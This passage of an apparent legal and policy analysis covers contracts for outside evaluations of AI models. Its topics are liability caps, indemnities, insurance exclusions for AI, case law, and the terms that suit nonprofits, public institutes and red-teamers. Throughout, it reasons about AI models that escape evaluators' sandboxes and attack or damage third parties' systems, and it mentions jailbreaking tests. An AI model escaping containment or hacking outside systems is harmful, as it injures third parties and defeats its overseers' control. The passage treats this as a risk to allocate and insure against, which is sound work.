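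## How high should the liability cap be, and what should fall outside it?

An indemnity sets the evaluator's share of a loss, and the liability cap limits how much of that share the evaluator has to pay. Most caps, like those in the published forms, are based on the price of the work.

A cap based on fees needs careful wording. If the developer agrees to pay $500,000 on completion and the model escapes on the second day, a cap equal to fees already paid would be zero. A cap that also counts fees still payable, as Anthropic's supplier form does, would be $500,000. A cap that counts only fees from the twelve months before a claim can also fall to zero. Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to come to light, and a lawsuit could easily take another year. Naming a fixed sum avoids both problems. The parties should also say whether the cap applies to each claim or to all claims together,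 because ten claims with a separate $500,000 cap each could cost the evaluator $5 million.

Evaluators like liability caps equal to their fee because they never have to pay a client more than the client has paid them. But the fee mostly reflects engineers' time and computing costs, while the harm depends on what the model can do and which systems it reaches. An evaluator might charge the same for a set of maths problems as for a hacking test without safeguards, but only the hacking test is likely to damage a third party's server.

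An evaluator could charge more for accepting more risk. If one job in 100 ended with the evaluator owing $4.2 million, the average cost would be $42,000 per job, or about 8% of a $500,000 fee, which many clients could afford. But the evaluator might owe the full $4.2 million on its third job, before the extra fees had added up to that much, so charging more helps mainly if the evaluator spends the extra money on insurance.

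In 2025 data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability but only 38% capped the customer's, according to Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*. For online software in general, the figures were 81% and 44%. These contracts are for AI products and usually use the seller's terms, whereas an evaluator may have to sign a large developer's terms. The percentages also don't show how high the caps are or what falls outside them.

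### A worked example

Suppose the fee is $500,000, outsiders' claims come to $6 million and the response costs $1 million. The developer pays the full $7 million first. An expert then finds the evaluator 60% at fault, so its share is $4.2 million and the developer's is $2.8 million.

| Limit on the evaluator's liability | Evaluator pays | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $0.5 million | $6.5 million |
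| $3 million super-cap | $3 million | $4 million |
| No cap, but the evaluator has only $3 million of insurance and assets | $3 million | $4 million |

Moving from the fee cap to the super-cap saves the developer $2.5 million. Removing the cap saves it nothing more, because the evaluator has no money left to pay. The evaluator would also be left with a $1.2 million debt, which would probably bankrupt it and deprive the developer of a supplier.

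Unlimited liability makes evaluators more careful, as developers may argue, but only up to a point. A firm that would go bankrupt at $3 million has little more to fear from a $30 million claim than from a $4.2 million one. Unlimited liability is more valuable to the developer if the evaluator belongs to a wealthy group and the parent company guarantees its debts.

A super-cap equal to everything the evaluator has would still leave it with nothing. If $2.5 million of its $3 million is insurance, a $2.5 million super-cap would cost the developer another $500,000 but let the evaluator keep operating. That may be a good bargain for a developer with few other evaluators to turn to.

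The super-cap does not bind outsiders, who could claim the full $6 million from the evaluator where joint liability applies. The evaluator therefore needs the developer to cover outsiders' claims above the super-cap and to count what the evaluator has paid outsiders toward it. For example, under a $3 million super-cap, an evaluator that has paid outsiders $1 million should owe the developer at most $2 million.

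The developer's promise must be exempt from the ordinary cap, or a clause limiting both sides' liability to one year's fees would reduce it to $500,000. Developers may resist an unlimited promise, but Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing disclosed uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

### Which losses need a different limit?

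Clients often ask for a long list of carve-outs. If the list covers everything likely to go wrong, the cap applies only to small disputes, such as one over a late report.

Breach of an isolation duty is the clearest example. The client can argue that the evaluator controls the network, and that a fee cap makes the evaluator's most important promise cheap to break. The evaluator can answer that nearly every serious incident would involve such a breach, so a carve-out would amount to unlimited liability, possibly for one engineer's mistake or a breach that involved no carelessness. A super-cap fits best, but the parties should choose it deliberately, because putting the isolation terms in a security attachment like Anthropic's could remove the limit without any discussion.

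The evaluator's indemnity should share one super-cap with its isolation duties. Under a $500,000 cap, the indemnity would cover only a twelfth of a $6 million claim, and the developer can fairly say that this defeats the indemnity's purpose. But an unlimited indemnity would make the evaluator's liability depend on whether the model reaches a hobbyist's website or a hospital, which the evaluator can't control. The super-cap should be shared because separate limits would let the developer claim $3 million for the breach and another $3 million under the indemnity for the same escape.

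Breaches of confidentiality can cause losses of very different sizes. A leaked test score may be embarrassing, but a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run the model indefinitely, and the developer can't get the copy back. Developers will want unlimited liability for weight theft. Evaluators can reply that no testing firm could pay what a leading model is worth, and that many evaluators use the model over an API and never hold the weights.

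A super-cap suits ordinary leaks and stolen API keys. The thief who stole METR's key used about $600,000 of credits, more than the fee in this example. If the evaluator must hold the weights, the parties could agree a separate, higher super-cap backed by its own insurance, and remove the limit only for deliberate theft or disclosure. It would be safer still for the developer to keep the weights and let the evaluator work on the developer's machines.

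Late notice should fall under the super-cap. Clients have a good case for penalising it, because sending a warning is largely within the evaluator's control and a delay can make the damage much worse. But evaluators will point out that a four-hour deadline is easy to miss by an hour on a Sunday. Unlimited liability, like the loss of a whole indemnity, could also discourage an evaluator from admitting a delay. Deliberately hiding an incident, however, should count as wilful misconduct.

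Gross negligence means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Clients argue that nobody should be able to limit their liability for recklessness. Evaluators worry that the term is vague and that almost any mistake can look grossly negligent after a serious incident. Excluding gross negligence from the cap is still appropriate, partly because courts in some places would disregard the cap anyway, but the contract should define the term. One definition is consciously ignoring an obvious and serious risk, for example by continuing a run after a named person has learned of an unexplained connection.

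Both sides will usually accept unlimited liability for wilful misconduct, but they may disagree about what it includes. An engineer who skips a connection test to meet a 48-hour deadline, for example, acts deliberately but without meaning harm. A similar dispute arose in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes*, where a software supplier abandoned a project after demanding more money. CCBJ's *The Public Policy Exception To The Enforceability Of Damage Waiver Clauses* explains that the contract excluded consequential damages except for "intentional misrepresentations, willful acts and gross negligence". New York's highest court decided in 1994 that "willful acts" did not include breaking the contract out of economic self-interest.

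An evaluation contract can avoid that argument by defining wilful misconduct as only deliberate concealment and acts that a person knows will cause harm or break the law. It should also state that the model's conduct is not wilful misconduct by either company. Otherwise the client might argue that a determined attack by the model removes the cap.

> *Illustrative clause:* "The Evaluator shall not owe the Client more than $3 million in total for Isolation Breaches, Outside Claims, Late Notice and Confidentiality Breaches in any contract year. This limit replaces the ordinary cap for those losses. Neither limit applies to Gross Negligence or Wilful Misconduct, as defined in Schedule 5."

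### How an exclusion of consequential loss can defeat an indemnity

A high super-cap is of little use if another clause excludes the loss. Drafters who exclude consequential loss usually have the client's own lost sales in mind, but words such as "lost revenue" may also cover money that the client pays to third parties.

In the worked example, suppose $4 million of the outsiders' $6 million claim is income they lost while their systems were down. The evaluator could argue that the contract excludes lost revenue, whoever lost it. It would then owe 60% of the remaining $3 million, or $1.8 million instead of $4.2 million. It might also argue that everything the developer pays to outsiders is only an indirect result of the breach, in which case it would owe just 60% of the response costs, or $600,000. The developer would reply that a payment it has to make is its own direct loss, whatever kind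 of loss the outsider suffered. The developer's reading seems more natural for an indemnity, but the developer shouldn't have to depend on a court agreeing.

The danger is greater when the exclusion is part of the indemnity itself, as in the California Supreme Court case *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025). A barbecue sauce company accused its manufacturer of secretly offering to copy the sauce and sell it directly to the company's main customer, Trader Joe's. The contract capped each side's liability at 24 months' revenue, but both the limitation clause and the indemnity provision also excluded lost profits. A federal trial court dismissed the company's $6 million claim because of the exclusions, so the cap made no difference. The company's appeal had consequences for liability caps generally.

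The simplest solution is to list the losses that the exclusion does not affect.

> *Illustrative clause:* "Sums that a party pays to outsiders, and Response Costs, are direct losses. The exclusion of consequential loss does not apply to them, even if they compensate an outsider for lost revenue or profits."

The exclusion should still cover the developer's own lost sales. A two-week delay to a major launch could cost far more than any evaluator could pay, and the developer can better plan for it, for example by leaving time for a second evaluation.

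### When will a court disregard the cap?

Courts generally enforce caps between businesses, but they make exceptions for serious misconduct. In New York, a leading example is the Court of Appeals' decision in *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (1992). The owner of a 42-storey Manhattan building had hired a company to monitor its fire alarm. An engineer phoned to have the service switched back on, but the dispatcher thought he wanted it switched off, and then ignored the fire signals that began minutes later. The owner sued the company and others for more than $7 million. The contract limited the company's liability to $250 or 10% of the annual charge, whichever was less.

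The court held that the contract could not protect the company from the consequences of gross negligence, but left for trial whether the dispatcher had been grossly negligent. New York's standard is demanding. It requires conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing or shows reckless indifference to other people's rights. In a later case, an alarm company's employee twice failed to respond to a burglary signal, and the court treated this as ordinary negligence and enforced the limit on liability.

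Ignoring a known fault puts the cap at greater risk. LexPlug's *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT Security Services, Inc* describes a burglary in which neither of a bank's two alarm systems alerted the police. Both security companies had limited their liability to $250. The bank alleged that they had known about malfunctions and done nothing, and New York's highest court held in 2012 that this could amount to gross negligence. By the same reasoning, an evaluator would probably keep its cap if it failed to notice an open connection, but might lose it if it saw unexplained traffic for weeks and carried on testing.

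The New York rule doesn't necessarily affect indemnities. Barclay Damon's *Indemnification Provision in Alarm Monitoring Contract Valid Despite Unresolved Questions of Fact* (2018) describes an appeal in which an alarm company had to indemnify a monitoring company that might have been grossly negligent. The court reasoned that an indemnity changes who pays the victim, whereas a limit on liability can leave the victim without compensation. An evaluator in New York might therefore lose its cap against the developer but still enforce the developer's promise to cover outsiders' claims.

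Section 1668 of California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or a violation of law. The manufacturer in the barbecue sauce case argued that its contract only limited damages and did not remove liability. The California Supreme Court rejected that distinction and held that limits on damages for wilful injury are invalid, even between businesses that negotiated them. It assumed, without deciding, that the manufacturer's alleged conduct was wilful injury.

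The ruling does not apply to a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. The cap could still apply if the engineer who skipped the connection test had broken only a contractual promise, but not if the engineer had knowingly let the model destroy the client's data. California courts also refuse to enforce releases for gross negligence, and the reasoning in the 2025 case suggests that they would not enforce a cap for it either. Section 1668 may matter most to evaluators because it mentions violations of law "whether willful or negligent". A client could argue that an evaluator also loses its cap if it carelessly breaks a data protection law.

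In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from limiting its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A business can limit its liability for other losses from negligence only if the limit is reasonable, which it has to prove. The same test applies to other breaches of contract if the business used its own standard terms. A negotiated cap on liability for failing to take reasonable care therefore has to be reasonable, but the test may not apply to a negotiated cap on liability for failing to achieve a promised result.

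When a contract limits liability to a fixed sum, the Act requires courts to consider what resources the business could expect to have and how far it could have insured itself. An evaluator with $3 million of available cover would find a $500,000 cap harder to defend than a $3 million one. These controls mostly do not apply if English law governs only because the parties chose it, which could matter to a US developer and an evaluator based elsewhere.

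### A live dispute over a software failure

The lawsuit between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike shows how much money can depend on these exceptions. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said its liability should be less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). If the lawyer is right, Delta would recover less than 2% of its claimed losses.

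Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 a judge let it pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrowed fraud claim. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that the judge relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. An evaluator that skipped a 30-second connection test could face a similar allegation.

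The ruling did not remove the cap. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that Georgia judges can dismiss a case at this stage only if certain that no claim could succeed. CrowdStrike's lawyer says the contract limits whatever remains to single-digit millions of dollars. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, and no judgment or settlement appears to have followed by early December.

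A cap limits what a company owes its customer, but not what it spends on its own response and defence. Even if CrowdStrike wins on the cap, the incident has been expensive. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* and the later quarterly report show costs of about $196 million after insurance by the end of April 2026, including fees for lawyers and other professional services.

### Which insurance policies might pay?

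An evaluator may have several policies, but insurers designed most of them for other kinds of accident.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Possible problem after a model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to people and damage to physical property | Often excludes lost data, and may exclude AI |
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions | Claims that the evaluator did its work badly | May exclude AI, or promises that go beyond ordinary professional duties |
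| Cyber | Intrusions into the evaluator's own systems, and sometimes harm that spreads from them | The evaluator's system attacked somebody else |
| Specialist AI | The AI risks named in the policy | May not cover testing without safeguards |

Older policies often covered AI by default because they did not mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, CG4047, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from a general liability policy. Its definition of generative AI includes models that produce text or code, so the exclusion would probably apply to a model that types commands into a terminal.

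An evaluator could argue that the loss arose from an open firewall and not from the AI. The insurer would reply that it arose from both. Lyons expects new disputes over how far these exclusions reach.

Insurers' main worry is that one AI error can produce many claims at once, and they have little loss history for setting prices. Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system that lets a factory ship thousands of defective products. An evaluator's shared sandbox poses the same problem, because one open connection can affect several developers and everyone their models attack.

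Insurers were already pulling back from AI risk before the July 2026 incidents, which added to the trend. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that month that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. After Anthropic's disclosure, *OpenAI escaped and hacked just days ago* (Sellers, 2026) said that the pattern of incidents mattered more to insurers than the details of each case. This suggests that a careful evaluator could get worse insurance terms because of its competitors' mistakes.

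By November, AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, said insurers were writing AI out of policies faster than they were writing it in (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in the subject, but the other accounts describe the same trend. In September, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposed four government interventions to help build a US market for AI insurance. No insurer appears to have said publicly how it would treat a model that escapes from an outside evaluator.

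Large developers can't rely on insurance either. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### When a promise goes further than the insurance

Liability policies commonly exclude liability that a company takes on by contract, unless it would have been liable anyway. In the worked example, the evaluator's 60% share is $4.2 million. If it had promised to cover every loss regardless of fault, it would owe the full $7 million, and its insurer might refuse to pay the extra $2.8 million. The insurer might also refuse to pay for breach of a duty of result, because the evaluator can breach that duty without being careless.

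A developer that insists on the broadest indemnity may therefore get a larger claim against the evaluator but no more insurance money. The developer should ask the evaluator's insurance broker to compare the draft contract with the policy before anyone signs. California law also does not allow insurance for wilful acts, so unlimited liability for wilful misconduct may be worth no more than the evaluator's own assets.

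An insurer that pays a developer's loss can usually take over the developer's claim against the evaluator, a right known as subrogation, but the parties can agree to waive it. Barclay Damon's *Abacus Highlights Significance Of Waiver-Of-Subrogation Clauses* (2012) discusses such a waiver in the bank burglary case. One of the two security companies, Diebold, had a contract that required the bank to recover any loss only from its insurer, and the court dismissed the claim against Diebold. The developer should ask its insurer to approve a waiver before agreeing to it, because waiving the right without permission could endanger its cover.

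### Matching the super-cap to the cover

The insurance available for a claim can be less than the amount on the certificate. Suppose an evaluator's policy pays up to $3 million a year for all claims, including legal costs. If another client has already claimed $1 million and the evaluator spends $400,000 on its defence, $1.6 million remains. A $3 million super-cap would exceed the available insurance by $1.4 million. The parties could avoid this shortfall by using a policy reserved for the one job, or by requiring the evaluator to replace cover that other claims have used up.

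Many professional and cyber policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, though the mistake may have happened earlier. An evaluator that cancelled such a policy after a three-day job in January would have no cover for an incident discovered in August. The contract should require the evaluator to keep the insurance, or buy an extension for late claims, for as long as outsiders can realistically sue.

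The parties also need to decide what happens if the insurer refuses to pay. If the super-cap equals whatever the insurer pays, the evaluator has less reason to buy good cover or challenge a refusal. If it is a fixed $2.5 million, the evaluator could go bankrupt because of an exclusion that its insurer added at the last renewal. A reasonable compromise is a fixed super-cap, with the insurer confirming in writing before testing begins that the policy covers harm caused by a model with reduced safeguards.

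> *Illustrative clause:* "The Super-Cap is the greater of $2.5 million and the amount that the Evaluator's insurers pay for the event. The Evaluator shall not start a run until its insurer has confirmed in writing that the policy covers the Model's actions. If the available cover falls below $2.5 million, the Evaluator shall tell the Client within two working days."

Some evaluators may not find an insurer that will give this confirmation at a price they can afford. The developer could then pay for a policy itself, or accept a lower super-cap and set aside money for losses above it. Either would protect the developer better than an unlimited promise from a firm with $500,000 in the bank.

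## How should the terms differ for nonprofits, public institutes and companies testing someone else's model?

The terms discussed so far suit a commercial evaluator that charges a fee, buys insurance and works for the company that built the model. Many evaluators don't fit that description. A nonprofit may work for free, and a government institute may have no power to promise an indemnity. A company that tests a product built on someone else's model may not have the right to authorise the test.

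### Should small or unpaid evaluators get easier terms?

The case for strict terms is that they protect third parties. A hospital loses the same $3 million whether a company or a charity ran the test that damaged its database, and if the charity has less money, the hospital needs more protection from it. Easier terms could also encourage developers to send their riskiest tests to the evaluator with the fewest duties.

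The argument against is that small evaluators may stop testing. Suppose a nonprofit runs 20 unpaid evaluations a year, and one evaluation in 100 leaves it owing $4.2 million, as in the earlier example. Its average cost would be $840,000 a year, with no fees to cover it. Each year it would also have about an 18% chance of at least one such claim, which could close it.

It would be a real loss if heavy liability drove outside evaluators away. METR's *Updates* records that its staff found new vulnerabilities when they attacked the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody appears to have measured how many evaluators such liability would deter.

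The parties can meet both concerns by keeping the safety duties the same for everyone and varying only the financial terms. Closing a firewall or sending a warning within four hours costs a nonprofit little more than it costs a company. But a nonprofit's liability cap should be a fixed sum that it could pay, with the developer covering outsiders' claims above it.

The parties should base that sum on the evaluator's accounts, because some nonprofits are well funded. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a $4.2 million claim would take about 6% of that. But donors gave the money for research, and some of it may be tied to particular projects.

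### When the evaluator works on the developer's machines

A developer can also reduce a nonprofit's risk by handling containment itself. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do.

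Anthropic owns the network in this arrangement, so it should be responsible for nearly all the isolation tasks that an outside evaluator would otherwise perform. It should also make the promises about the sandbox, because a METR employee who starts a run has to rely on them. METR can promise to use only the accounts it receives, stay within the agreed scope and leave the security settings alone.

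METR still carries some risk. If one of its employees wrote a reckless prompt or ignored an alarm, an outsider could sue METR for negligence even though Anthropic owned the machines. Employee-like access does not make the six people Anthropic's employees. California requires employers to indemnify staff for losses they suffer in doing their jobs, but METR would normally owe that protection, not Anthropic. The contract should therefore require Anthropic to cover losses from honest mistakes in authorised work, as it would for its own staff. Neither organisation appears to have published the terms of their agreement.

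Leaks also remain a risk. METR's confidentiality measures mainly address leaks through conversation and infrastructure, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Using company equipment moves much of the infrastructure risk to Anthropic but doesn't reduce the risk of leaks through conversation.

The measures against leaks can also keep urgent warnings from the evaluator's own staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the METR team is separated from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. If the team found that a model can escape from a type of sandbox that METR also uses for its own evaluations, the colleagues who run those evaluations would need to know at once. The right to warn other clients about a fault should therefore extend to the evaluator's own staff.

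The contract also needs to state where each run takes place. If METR tests one model in Anthropic's offices and another on its own servers, the isolation duties should change with the location. Otherwise the contract could require METR to control Anthropic's firewall, or leave no one responsible for METR's.

### Who decides what the evaluator can publish?

A developer that pays for a nonprofit's mistakes gains some influence over it, so the nonprofit's right to publish needs firm protection. 春夏冬 describes the three levels of access that Anthropic has set out.

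| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow study | What Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require redactions in defined categories |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | The same as at level 2 |

At levels 2 and 3, Anthropic cannot veto publication, and the evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information belongs to one of the categories. It also withholds some information from METR, including customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture. Anthropic argues that architecture is especially sensitive and usually matters little to a risk assessment. The exclusion for privileged material could cause more trouble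 after an incident, because an important report might have gone through the company's lawyers.

These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could block the review or redact any of it. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic did neither, and that its comments changed no conclusions. An unused veto can still influence evaluators, who may leave out criticism they expect the company to reject.

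METR could freely share the main conclusions of its November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This followed an approach to risk assessment that METR had published on 14 October, under which it could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended heavily on them.

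The redaction right was also broader than the one Anthropic announced in October. METR describes it as covering "any non-public information", whereas the announced right was limited to defined categories. The two organisations may have agreed separate terms for this assessment. Because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, a right this broad lets the company remove nearly all the evidence while leaving the conclusion in place.

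Even so, METR could publish a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Outsiders now have to take much of the November report on trust. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the UK House of Commons, asked for the full text. Anthropic refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In a reply with the same title and date, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason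 to withhold it from a committee.

The parties could apply Byrne's distinction in a contract by naming an independent person who may read the redacted passages and state publicly whether they support the conclusion. They should also agree that no redaction can cover facts that an outsider needs to protect itself, such as the address of a system that a model has entered.

A company may avoid an embarrassing report by withdrawing before the evaluator writes it. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could not veto the final report, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The contract should let the evaluator announce that an evaluation ended early and who ended it, even though a developer may have good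 reasons for ending one.

### Does the developer's protection weaken the evaluator's independence?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where living with or dating the people being audited would generally count as a conflict of interest.

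METR's funding is a partial answer, because it comes from donations. METR has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use a significant amount of free access to their models. The criticism about revocation is harder to answer, because METR cannot study a company's internal systems without the company's permission. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which do not remove this problem.

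Liability can make such dependence worse. Anthropic's criteria for independence include not depending on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator that would go bankrupt without Anthropic's indemnity arguably fails that test, even if it never takes a fee. If Anthropic could cancel the indemnity after a critical report, or decide alone that the evaluator had been careless, the evaluator would have a strong reason to soften its criticism.

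The contract should make the protection hard to withdraw. The indemnity should continue to cover every run that took place before the relationship ended, and an independent expert should decide any dispute about carelessness.

> *Illustrative clause:* "The Developer may not reduce, delay or withdraw this indemnity because of anything the Evaluator publishes or declines to publish. Ending this Agreement does not affect the indemnity for any run that began before the Agreement ended."

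Buying insurance for the evaluator in advance would be better still, because the developer could not threaten to withhold money it had already spent. A fund paid for by several developers would also weaken the evaluator's financial tie to any one of them. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government money to pay for evaluations in the long run, but that neither source exists yet. For now, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering funding, access and independence. The proposal would be more useful to small evaluators if it also dealt with who pays outsiders.

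### What can a public institute promise?

A government body may be legally unable to promise money even when it has plenty. In the United States, the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. An unlimited indemnity could break that rule as soon as an official signs it, because nobody knows how much it might cost.

NIST, the US standards agency, wrote the *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data* for ARIA, a research programme that tests AI dialogue systems. Under the agreement, neither side indemnifies the other. A short liability clause refers instead to federal laws, including the Anti-Deficiency Act and the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim compensation for the negligence of government employees.

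An outsider could therefore have a claim against the government, but the Tort Claims Act leaves important gaps. It does not cover the negligence of independent contractors, and NIST planned to have contractors build and manage the web interface for the tests. NIST remains responsible to the AI company for work it delegates, but an outsider harmed by a contractor's mistake would normally have to sue the contractor. The Act also excludes claims based on decisions that involve policy judgement, and the government might argue that giving a model internet access was such a decision. That argument would be much weaker if an official had ignored a mandatory rule to test the firewall, so a public institute has good reason to make its safety checks compulsory.

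The ARIA agreement suits the low-risk tests NIST wrote it for, in which chatbots plan meals, suggest routes or discuss television without giving away the plot. Under the agreement, the AI company supplies its software without warranties. If a government institute copied that term for a hacking test, it would have no promise that the developer had disclosed earlier escapes by the model. An institute that cannot offer an indemnity can still ask for that information.

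The agreement is stronger on publication. NIST may publish anonymised results and its own analysis without the company's approval. A company can leave on 30 days' notice, but it cannot stop NIST using responses the system already produced. NIST therefore has much better protection against a company withdrawing quietly than METR had in its pilot.

British rules are more flexible. The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, treats an indemnity as a contingent liability, a cost that arises only if a particular event happens. Novel or contentious indemnities need the Treasury's approval, and a department normally has to notify Parliament before taking on a liability of £300,000 or more outside its ordinary business. AISI is part of a government department, so it could probably accept a modest fixed liability much faster than an unlimited one. A super-cap based on insurance would suit it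 poorly, because British government departments generally do not buy commercial insurance.

Developers may object that a public institute can be careless too, as AISI's July tests showed. Even without an indemnity, the developer can ask a court to make the institute contribute to an outsider's damages. The developer can also set technical conditions for access, but it should be wary of demanding financial terms the institute has no legal power to accept, since that would amount to refusing the test.

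Developers can also refuse to let an outside evaluator test a model. Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The decision came a few weeks after AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 had done in its tests, and it reportedly caused concern in the British government.

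Neither side appears to have explained the decision publicly. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". In the December letter to Byrne, White said Anthropic greatly values its work with the institute. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations may explain the decision, although Ticong points out that AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was unhappy about the July tests, though the timing might suggest it.

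Whatever the reason, AISI lost the chance to find problems while Anthropic could still fix them before launch. A public institute that relies on voluntary access should at least ask the developer to promise early notice and written reasons if it decides to withhold a model. The institute could then tell the public that it had not tested the model, and why.

### Researchers who have no contract

Independent researchers often test public models without asking the developer. They have no indemnity or liability cap, and the developer's terms may forbid the testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that fear of losing an account or being sued discourages useful safety research, and proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments.

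A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The developer could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, decide which researchers qualify, and would offer an independent appeal to anyone it locked out. These steps matter because a developer's automated filters can't easily distinguish a researcher asking for malware from a criminal doing the same.

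No leading developer appears to have adopted the whole proposal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some academic safety research after seeing a draft, though its limits remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. The US government, however, declined in 2024 to exempt AI safety research from a copyright law against bypassing digital locks.

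Even full adoption of the safe harbour would not protect researchers from claims by outsiders, because a developer can waive only its own right to sue. If a researcher's agent escaped a home-made sandbox and deleted a hospital's records, the hospital could still sue the researcher personally.

Public models usually pose less risk because their safeguards are on. Models whose weights anyone can download pose more, since a researcher can remove the safeguards without the developer's help. A safe harbour from the developer is of little use for these models because the researcher may not need the developer's permission or an account.

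Developers could improve a safe harbour by making it conditional on isolation and timely warnings. They could also offer approved researchers a ready-made sandbox on the developer's servers, which would give an individual some of the protection that METR has at Anthropic. A researcher who wants to test a model's hacking ability without safeguards should probably work through a university or another institution that has insurance.

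### Testing an application built on another company's model

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a developer's model and hires an evaluator to attack the agent. The travel company is the client, but it did not train the model, can't change it, and may not be allowed to authorise the attack.

Model providers' terms commonly prohibit bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, has barred jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) without Anthropic's authorisation. A red-teamer who tries hundreds of jailbreaks through the travel company's account could get it suspended, which might stop the live booking service from working. The evaluator should therefore use a separate account, ideally one the provider has approved for testing.

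Testing can also affect the provider's indemnity. OpenAI's terms have excluded copyright claims where the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, so a test that switches off a filter could fall within that exclusion. Microsoft, by contrast, has required some customers to test their applications for copied material, by red-teaming or another accepted method, and retain the results in order to keep their copyright protection. Providers change their terms often, so the client needs to read the current version.

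Losing a copyright indemnity would matter little after a break-in. The travel company's larger problem is that it may be unable to recover its loss from the provider. If it pays the provider $60,000 a year and the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, it could recover at most 2% of a $3 million claim.

This changes who should bear losses that neither party could have prevented. The travel company should normally bear them, because it chose to connect the model to real systems and profits from the product. The developer is the natural choice when it is the client, but here it has not signed the evaluation contract. The travel company may have less money than a leading developer, so the evaluator should check its insurance before agreeing.

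The client should obtain the necessary consents before the first test.

| Who must consent | What the consent should cover |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The evaluator, the account, the methods and the dates; no suspension for approved tests; no effect on any indemnity |
| Cloud company that hosts the application | Attacks on the servers, including any limits on traffic |
| Owners of connected systems, such as the airline and the card processor | Any real request that the agent might send them, or confirmation that it will reach only test copies |

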